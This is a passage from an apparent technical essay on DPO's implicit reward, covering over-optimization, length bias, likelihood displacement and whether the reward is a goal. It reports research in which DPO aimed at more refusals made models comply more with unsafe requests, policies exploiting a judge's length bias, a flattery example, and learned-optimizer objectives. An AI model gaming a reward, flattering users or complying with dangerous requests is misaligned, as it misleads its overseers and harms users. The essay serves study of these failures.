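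The implicit reward's apparent advantage may come from the choice of pairs, which were taken from the dataset that DICE had built. Each pair would then consist of the responses that the length-corrected implicit reward had scored highest and lowest, where its score gap is largest. An explicit model might do as well on pairs chosen by its own scores. The test also compared only the labels and didn't train a policy on the explicit model's choices.

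Lin and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of label. They started with an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, and then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Source of labels | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
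| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Labels from the explicit model raised plain DPO's AlpacaEval score by almost 4 points, and labels from the implicit reward raised it by 1. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a 1-point gain is about as large as the sampling error.

Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit model ranking unfamiliar data better, which matters because both the prompts and the policy change during iterative DPO. DICE took its prompts from the preference data the models had already trained on, which should suit the implicit reward better. The two experiments also used different models, and we don't know how DICE's length penalty would have changed the Gemma results. In the only direct comparison of the resulting policies so far, the one trained with the explicit model did better, but the comparison covers only one small language model.

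### Picking preference pairs by reward gap

The implicit reward can also help select labeled pairs for training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) scored every pair in four preference datasets with a DPO-trained Llama-3-8B and the supervised model it was trained from. They then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the lowest reward margin.

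The first three columns of results show AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after DPO. The model scored 2.6% before DPO. The last three columns show the *RewardBench* accuracy of explicit reward models trained from Gemma-2-2B.

| Dataset | DPO: lowest-margin 10% | DPO: random 10% | DPO: all pairs | Reward model: lowest-margin 10% | Reward model: random 10% | Reward model: all pairs |
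|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data in every row, by about a point for DPO and by 1 to 4 points for reward models. For DPO, a random tenth already did about as well as the full dataset, so the comparison with the full data is less impressive than it sounds. Qi and colleagues write that their subsets beat the full datasets in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward model results the subsets did so in only 11 of 20. On Skywork, accuracy on the reasoning section was 61% with the selected pairs and 84% with the full dataset.

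Their explanation is that, among the pairs the implicit reward ranks correctly, those with a margin near zero have the largest gradients. But they sort by the signed margin, which puts incorrectly ranked pairs first. Unless the scoring model ranks more than 90% of the pairs correctly, the lowest 10% contains only pairs on which the implicit reward disagrees with the label. In the ranking tests above, implicit rewards seldom reached that accuracy on general preference data.

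So the method probably trains models on the scoring model's mistakes. Training on pairs where the labels and the scoring model disagreed improved the models. It should have harmed them if most of those labels were wrong. This suggests that many of the labels were right and that the models learned something from these pairs that the scoring model had missed. If so, the reward margin is useful for finding informative pairs even where the implicit reward is wrong.

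### Multiplying the log ratio during generation

The same log ratio can change what a model writes without any further training. At each position, a program computes the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model and combines them:

$$\pi_\lambda(y_t \mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

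With λ = 0 this is the reference model, and with λ = 1 it is the trained policy. Values in between undo part of the training. Values above 1 extrapolate, so any token that training made more likely becomes even more likely.

Applying the formula to whole responses gives the optimal policy for the implicit reward with a KL penalty of β/λ. Setting λ = 2 is therefore equivalent to halving β after training, and gives the same policy as the idealized round of self-labeling above. Applying the formula token by token only approximates the optimal policy, because it ignores how each token affects later choices.

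Responses A and B from earlier have log ratios of 8 and −2. Setting λ = 2 moves A's log-probability from −42 to −34 and B's from −38 to −40, before dividing by the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A is then about 400 times as likely as B.

Extrapolation amplifies errors in the same way. Suppose a token is wrong in some context, and training happened to raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. That hardly matters in ordinary use, but with λ = 3, the program multiplies the original 0.0001 by 1,000, and the token appears about 9% of the time.

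### Using a small model to guide a large one

The log ratio doesn't have to come from the model that writes the text. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, added the log ratio of a small model to a large model without fine-tuning:

$$\log \pi_{\text{large base}} + \log \pi_{\text{small tuned}} - \log \pi_{\text{small base}}$$

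The method combines a large base model with a small tuned one and normalizes the result at each token. The aim is to use both the large model's knowledge and the small model's training in answering questions. In one illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small model is tuned to answer with a place but lacks the information to pick the right one. The large model has the facts but may give his year of birth instead. Together they produce the right city.

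Mitchell and colleagues tested guiding a large base model with a small tuned one in three model families. On average, this achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from switching to the large tuned model. The improvement in helpfulness was smaller. GPT-4 judged both factual accuracy and helpfulness. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with human fact-checkers only 61% of the time, but when the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was usually right.

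Most of this is weak evidence about DPO, because the tuned models in the main experiments had learned from example answers or from RLHF. Mitchell and colleagues did use DPO to train two copies of Llama-2-7B, one on preferences about helpfulness and the other on preferences about harmlessness. They then steered generation with a weighted average of the two implicit rewards. Changing the weights gave a smooth trade-off between helpful and harmless answers, and adding the average to the 70-billion-parameter base model improved the trade-off across its whole range. The combined weights never exceeded 1, so these results don't show how far one can extrapolate.

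Adding log-probabilities token by token works only if all the models have the same vocabulary. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by using the small models' log ratio to choose among pieces of text. The large model continues each of several unfinished responses in a few different ways, a chunk of tokens at a time. The program keeps the few extended responses with the highest log ratios under the small models, then repeats the process. This also works with commercial models that return only text.

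Using Zephyr-7B-beta and its untuned version as guides raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Zephyr's own win rate is only about 10%, so its implicit reward can help choose among answers much better than its own. The large model still writes every chunk, which limits how much damage a wrong score can do. Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger steering, from more candidates or shorter chunks, can push the text too far from the large model's normal output and over-optimize the reward.

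Later projects such as PRIME use the token-level log ratio during training instead, where they can update it as the policy changes.

### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

Over-optimization means that a model's score on a learned reward keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for explicit reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimized against those trained models.

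Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same pattern of overoptimization even though plain DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

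As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. Many of the runs that ended far from the reference model did best after only a quarter of the training data. A formula from the earlier work on explicit reward models fits the curve well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When $b$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the fit is only weak evidence for this exact shape.

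The smallest model began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than the other two losses, and the win rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly declined. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's ranking accuracy had no clear relationship with the win rate, so a developer could not have used accuracy to decide when to stop training.

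RLHF over-optimizes when training finds responses that the reward model overrates. DPO can over-optimize without searching for such responses, because any error in the implicit reward also changes what the policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues trace these errors to responses missing from the data. To check that the problem isn't limited to large language models, they trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two short sequences of choices. With all three losses, the probability of both sequences in the pair fell, and substantial probability moved to sequences that were not in the data.

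### How length contributes

The best-documented flaw that DPO amplifies is a bias toward long responses. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets in which the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in the dialogue data and 38 against 35 in the summaries. The DPO models still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made the answers longer.

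The implicit reward had almost no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policies' own responses. A ranking test on held-out pairs would not have revealed this. Tokens that a policy writes itself have a positive expected log ratio, which may account for some of the correlation, but the policies also wrote longer answers, so the correlation can't just be an artifact of the scoring.

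Park and colleagues correct for length inside the DPO loss by adding a term to the reward margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

When the chosen response is longer, the extra term already accounts for part of the preference, so the log ratio has to account for less of it. When the chosen response is shorter, the pair gets more weight.

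In the dialogue experiment, the standard DPO model's answers nearly doubled in length and its win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch. The length-corrected model improved steadily for two epochs. Its final win rate was higher than standard DPO's, its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly exploits GPT-4's bias toward long answers and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

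The best place to apply the correction is less clear. Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr on self-labeled pairs and got length-controlled win rates of 16.3% and 16.0% when they put the penalty in the loss at two strengths, and 18.9% when they used it to choose the pairs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes the likelihood of a response, and reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

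Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the length term and still saw its win rate rise and then fall, possibly more steeply than without the term. They also found that length predicted the log ratio of a model's own summaries better for smaller models and for models that had stayed close to the reference. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. That feature is often length, but after correcting for it, the policy can still exploit others.

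## Whether the policy writes what its implicit reward favors

Over-optimization comes from errors in the implicit reward. But even when the implicit reward ranks two responses correctly, the policy can be more likely to write the worse one, as with responses A and B. This can happen because the implicit reward ranks responses by how much training raised their probabilities, not by how probable they are now.

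### How far training must go to reverse a pair

Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward gives the policy's own preference between the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta} - c, \qquad c = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

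The number $c$ is the reference model's head start for the rejected response. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the margin is above zero, but the policy makes the chosen response more probable only once the margin exceeds $\beta c$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, turn this into a threshold for the loss. The policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one if and only if

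$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Head start $c$ | Reward margin needed | Loss needed | Predicted preference for the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 95% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

It is not unusual for the reference model to give the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one. If tokens average a log-probability of −0.5, this happens when the chosen response is 100 tokens longer. With β = 0.01, the policy needs an implicit reward margin of only 0.5 on such a pair to make the chosen response more probable, which explains why the policy's probabilities agreed with the labels more often in Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments when β was smaller.

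Even the optimal policy can leave a pair in the wrong order, so failing to reverse one isn't always a training failure. Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one only if $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ exceeds $c$, where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen response and $c$ is the rejected response's lead in log-probability under the reference model. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would still write the rejected response more often whenever $c$ was above 13.9.

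### How often the two orders disagree

Chen and colleagues found that on most common preference datasets, released models give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in fewer than 60% of pairs. They call this measure ranking accuracy, but unlike the ranking accuracy of the implicit reward, it leaves out the reference model.

On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, Zephyr-7B and Tulu-2-7B, both trained with DPO, gave the chosen response the higher probability in 42% of pairs. Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, both trained with RLHF, did so in 40%, so using a separate reward model, as RLHF does, doesn't remove the problem. Chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their total log-probability, but averaging the log-probability over tokens raised the figures only to 53% or 54%.

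For comparison, Chen and colleagues calculated what perfect training would achieve. For total log-probability, the median over a range of β values was between 93% and 99%. I suspect these figures are too high. When all recorded raters agreed, the calculation used a preference just short of 100%, which implies a very large reward margin, even though a few raters often agree by chance.

GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B were also trained with DPO on HH-RLHF to see what happens during training. In the Pythia run, which is described in the most detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the margin widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the *training* pairs it had initially ranked incorrectly. Further training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting.

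*SimPO* reports that, among UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the model gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token almost half the time. Among the correctly ranked pairs, the reward order therefore barely predicts which response is more probable per token under the policy.

A policy can correctly order the texts in preference pairs, which other writers or models produced, while its own answers get worse. Chen and colleagues tracked a Pythia-2.8B model during DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 500 prompts. At first, the policy's agreement with the preference labels and its win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, agreement kept rising while the win rate fell.

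*SimPO* removes the mismatch by using average log-probability as the reward, and it outperformed DPO in all four of its main AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. For instance, with a model built on the Mistral-7B base model, its length-controlled win rate was 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO. The paper also tested a version that uses total log-probability as the reward, which matches the probabilities used in sampling. That version scored only 11.9%, and its output contained long, repetitive passages. Agreement between reward and probability is evidently not enough to produce *SimPO*'s gains, and averaging over tokens must account for much of its advantage.

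### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so training can lower it by making both responses less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. Suppose both responses start at a log-probability of −50, and training moves the chosen one to −55 and the rejected one to −75. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.5, so the margin is 2. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less probable.

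Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. If training started from the reference model, this is equivalent to the chosen responses having a negative average implicit reward.

Some decline in the likelihood of chosen responses is to be expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO makes it inevitable. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over text that the reference model writes, equals minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses until it reproduced their distribution, their average log ratio must fall below zero as soon as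 the policy moves away from the reference model.

However, the chosen responses do not "inevitably" lose probability. When the reference model writes both responses in each pair, the argument limits only the average over chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen ones can still gain probability if the rejected ones lose more.

The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their simplest experiments used the yes-or-no prompts of the Persona dataset. They gave each model a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO on one prompt whose chosen and rejected answers were each a single token. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

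| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space before it, and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", and "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless because the model still answers yes. In the other two rows, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Earlier work had attributed such effects to limited model capacity, interactions between training examples, or the fine-tuning before DPO. Here the training used a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out interactions between examples. The effect was also similar in base models that had not been fine-tuned before DPO.

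### Why "Yes" gains

Razin and colleagues start their explanation from the network's last layer, which has a vector of weights for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of this vector with the hidden representation. Unlike the analyses with fixed representations, theirs lets training change the representation. Training moves it in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. This raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way, including tokens that appear in neither response.

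A simplified example shows how this favors "Yes". Suppose one number in the hidden representation tracks agreement, with weights of 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between the weights for "No" and "Never" is +1, so training raises this number. Raising it by 1 has the following effect:

| Token | Weight | Probability before | Probability after | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
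| Yes | 2 | 5% | 53% | 2.4 |
| No | −1 | 85% | 45% | −0.6 |
| Never | −2 | 10% | 2% | −1.6 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the label required. Both have lost probability, and the model now mostly answers "Yes".

In the last column, "Yes" has the highest implicit reward of the three responses, so the policy and its implicit reward agree here. But the reward is wrong about "Yes", which nobody compared with the other two. A test on pairs of "No" and "Never" would still show perfect ranking accuracy.

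For responses with many tokens, the similarity of the hidden representations also matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = \big\langle H(y_w), H(y_l) \big\rangle - \big\|H(y_w)\big\|^2$$

Here $H(y)$ is the sum of the hidden representations just before each token of the response. When the score is high, the network represents the two responses similarly, so lowering the probability of the rejected response tends to lower the probability of the chosen one too.

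They sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Without exception, sets with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of the chosen responses, while sets with low scores raised it. Neither edit distance, which had been suggested earlier for finding troublesome pairs, nor the similarity of the final hidden representations predicted the drops.

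### How DPO made models refuse less

Displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction following, where many different answers are acceptable, but it can be harmful when a model should refuse a dangerous request. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe prompts, refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled which responses were refusals, and these were preferred over non-refusals. When both or neither were refusals, a small reward model picked the preferred response.

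DPO on these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such pairs resemble the pair "No" and "Never", and tended to have high CHES scores. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

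Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering increased refusals more. Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses caused no displacement, so the result doesn't show that DPO generally makes models less safe.

Mathematics is another area where displacement should do harm, because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point when reviewing several earlier findings that DPO tends to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning. Displacement may also partly explain why the Llama model that Yuan and colleagues trained became so much worse at solving problems.

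### The squeezing effect

A second account, the squeezing effect, explains why the lost probability often goes to whatever was already most likely. When training lowers a token's probability under the softmax, a gradient step reduces that token's logit and raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. The most probable of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one step of size 1 against a rejected token that was already unlikely.

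| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 80% | +0.80 | 89.0% |
| Second | 15% | +0.15 | 8.7% |
| Third | 4% | +0.04 | 2.1% |
| Rejected | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

The rejected token had a probability of only 1%, but the second and third tokens together lost more than 8 percentage points. If a good answer starts with one of those two tokens, that answer has become less likely even though no label marked it as rejected. For a pair of one-token answers to the same prompt, with fixed hidden representations, the upward push on the chosen token cancels these side effects. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected texts soon diverge, so the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts and may not cancel.

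*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis and traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the effect to rejected responses that are already easy to recognize as bad. DPO reduces the weight of pairs containing such responses, but often not by enough.

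This helps explain why it matters who wrote the training responses. If another model wrote them, the policy may assign very low probability to the rejected ones from the start, which is when squeezing is worst. The chosen ones may also be too unlikely for the policy to learn. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that DPO can hardly teach a response that the reference model gives almost no probability, and recommends data closer to what the policy would write.

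### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods try to stop the fall in chosen responses by changing the loss or the optimizer.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance. In its DPO runs, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. With the proposed loss, SQUAREDPO, the figure was 4.21%. The further a chosen response's probability falls below its reference value, the more strongly SQUAREDPO pulls it back.

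Luo and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update at slightly shifted weights. Shifting only the last layer adds negligible computation. On GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, sharpness-aware training raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed the fall in the probability of rejected ones, and stopped the most probable response from becoming more probable. They also report consistent improvements on benchmarks with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

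*ACPO* (2026) introduces a method for vision-language models that limits how far training can lower the probability of the chosen response. Under standard DPO, the implicit reward of chosen responses rose briefly and then declined to about 2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. *ACPO* kept the chosen reward higher and made the margin between the two slightly larger. Because the chosen reward under DPO stayed positive, the chosen responses were still more probable than under the reference model and had lost only part of an earlier gain. The paper presents this decline as likelihood displacement, but it does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of the term.

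*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalized form of DPO with an added term that trains on the chosen responses. The term largely prevented displacement, in which the chosen responses lose probability, but the models still got worse at tasks outside the target of training. The paper also cites a comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple tests. Claims of consistent gains from a new variant, including *SimPO*'s, therefore deserve some suspicion.

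Keeping the probability of chosen responses from falling makes the sign of their implicit reward less misleading, since a good response no longer ends up with a negative reward. But it doesn't make the ranking of responses by implicit reward agree with their ranking by probability under the policy. Whatever loss or optimizer produced the policy, a response's log-probability is its log ratio plus its log-probability under the reference model. These methods can change the size of the log ratio, but they don't remove the reference model's contribution.

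Some remedies make the original reward formula less suitable. In SQUAREDPO, the strength of the penalty varies from response to response, so multiplying the log ratio by a single β no longer gives the reward used in training. Of the methods here, only *SimPO* makes ranking by reward identical to ranking by average log-probability. The results for the other remedies mostly concern probabilities and benchmark scores, so it is unclear whether these remedies help the implicit reward rank unfamiliar responses.

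### What the reward alone predicts

If we know β, the implicit reward gives the exact factor, $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, by which training multiplied a response's probability. Because a reference probability can't exceed 1, the policy's probability can't exceed this factor. A strongly negative reward therefore rules a response out as a common output, even without the reference model. The same limit applies to a whole group of responses. If every possible insulting reply to a prompt had an implicit reward of −0.5 or lower, then with β = 0.1 the policy would insult the user at most 0.7% of the time. (In practice, nobody can check every insult.)

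A high implicit reward does not mean that the policy will often write a response. With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.5 means the policy is 148 times as likely as the reference model to write the response. If the reference model wrote it once in 10,000 attempts, the policy writes it about 1.5% of the time, but if the reference model wrote it once in a billion, the policy still almost never does. To predict how often the policy gives an answer, or which of two answers it gives more often, one also needs the reference model's probabilities. Someone with access to the policy can read its probabilities directly.

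The rewards of stored pairs also cannot show whether probability has been displaced to responses outside the data. Negative rewards on the chosen responses show that those responses have lost probability, but not which responses gained it. Finding out requires sampling from the policy and reading the answers. Scoring the samples with the implicit reward is not enough, because a policy's own responses have a positive log ratio on average even when they are bad. In the refusal experiment, some of the harmful answers must have had positive implicit rewards, since the policy had become more likely to comply.

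## Whether the implicit reward is a goal of the policy

Since some harmful answers had positive implicit rewards in the refusal experiment, it is tempting to conclude that the models had come to want to comply with dangerous requests. Someone who says that a DPO model pursues its implicit reward could mean any of four things:

- Optimality: the policy is the mathematical optimum for the reward.
- Prediction: the reward predicts what the policy will do in new situations.
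- Representation: the network computes something like the reward while it runs.
- Causation: that computation helps determine what the network writes.

Algebra is enough to determine whether the policy is optimal for the implicit reward, and observing the policy's behavior can test whether the reward predicts it. Determining whether the policy represents the reward, and whether that representation causes its behavior, requires looking inside the network. Only the causal claim is close to what people ordinarily mean by a goal.

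### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues describe the trained model as the optimal policy for its implicit reward. That is true, but it is just as true of models that nobody trained with DPO. Take any policy π and any reference model that gives every response a probability above zero. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective of a candidate policy $q$ under their implicit reward is

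$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

Substituting the implicit reward of a policy π into the KL-regularized objective cancels out the reference model and leaves only a penalty proportional to the candidate policy's KL divergence from π. This penalty is zero for π and positive for any other candidate, so π maximizes the objective, at a value of zero. The proof doesn't depend on preferences, labels or training.

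If someone adds random noise to a DPO model's weights until it writes gibberish, the damaged model still has an implicit reward and is exactly optimal for it. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. If the DPO model and the reference model are swapped, every implicit reward changes sign, and the model from before DPO training is optimal for the opposite reward.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive supervised fine-tuning on example answers as another way of learning an implicit reward. They describe both this method and DPO as searching a space of pairs, each consisting of a reward and its optimal policy. But every policy has a matching reward, so no training method could leave that space, and even adding random noise to the weights would move through it.

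### A policy that flatters less but still flatters

The implicit reward measures a change from the reference model, and that change can be small compared with the behavior that was already there. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 80% of its responses and DPO lowers this to 70%. Assume for simplicity that training multiplies the probability of every flattering response by one factor and the probability of every other response by another.

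| Response | Reference model | Policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80% | 70% | −0.13β |
| Not flattering | 20% | 30% | +0.41β |

This policy flatters in seven responses out of ten, although its rewards alone might suggest that it is averse to flattery. An agent that maximized only this reward would never flatter, and would average 0.41β per response, compared with the policy's 0.03β. The policy is optimal only because the objective also includes the KL penalty. Never flattering would incur a penalty of 1.61β and lower the objective to −1.20β, compared with zero for the policy. The implicit reward leaves out the tendency to flatter, which comes from the reference model.

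### What behavior reveals about rewards

An agent's behavior depends on what it wants and how it chooses actions to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, prove that we can't separate the two by observing a policy. A planner that perfectly maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimizes the opposite reward, and also like a system that follows a fixed rule and has no reward. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd explanations like these can be about as simple as any other.

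The flattery example has the same problem. Each row of the next table assumes a different default behavior, and the policy departs from that default only when the reward outweighs the KL penalty. A policy that flatters 70% of the time is optimal in all three rows.

| Assumed default rate of flattery | Reward of flattering | Reward of not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.13β | +0.41β |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
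| 50% | +0.34β | −0.51β |

So the same policy's inferred reward for flattery is negative, zero or positive, depending on the default. DPO's formula gives a single answer because it takes the reference model from training as the default and assumes an exact optimizer with a known β. That is a sensible choice for measuring what training did, but the policy's behavior doesn't show that the network works this way.

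Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which differences between rewards cannot be identified even when we know how the agent plans. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference labels can also fail to distinguish a feature that makes responses good from one that merely accompanies good responses, and that collecting more labels doesn't remove the ambiguity.

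### The case for taking the reward seriously

Lambert considers DPO widely misunderstood on this point and writes that it "is learning a reward model at its core". The implicit reward has advantages over other ways of studying what a model learned, because it is exact and can be computed without training a classifier on the network's internal activity or choosing which layer to examine.

The implicit reward, together with β and the reference model, determines the policy, so it reflects every change in the output distribution, intended or not. An explicit reward model can show only what developers trained a policy toward, which may differ from what the policy learned.

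Completeness is useful because DPO sometimes teaches behaviors that nobody intended. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* examines a harmful behavior that OLMo 2, a family of open models, picked up during DPO, though nobody had planted it in the data. Any harmful response that became more likely during DPO has a positive implicit reward, so scoring such responses would expose the change. But the scores wouldn't identify the training pairs responsible. To test which pairs were, Goodfire ranked the preference pairs by how much they seemed to contribute, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the DPO training.

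### The case against calling it a goal

The implicit reward's completeness is also the best reason to doubt that it is a goal. It reproduces every change in probability that training causes, including side effects such as the probability that likelihood displacement moves to responses nobody compared. And because the policy is always optimal for this reward, it can never make a mistake in pursuing it. We normally think of a goal as something an agent can fail to achieve. For example, we can call a chess player's move a blunder only because the goal of winning is separate from the player's behavior.

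*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective that training uses to select a network from any objective the network itself has. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. A network can perform well in training without being an optimizer in this sense. If it is one, its objective may still differ from the one used in training.

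In DPO, the preferences behind the labels are distinct from the implicit reward that we compute from the trained network, and both are distinct from any objective the network may represent. The loss connects the labels to the log ratio, but it does not constrain how the network produces its probabilities.

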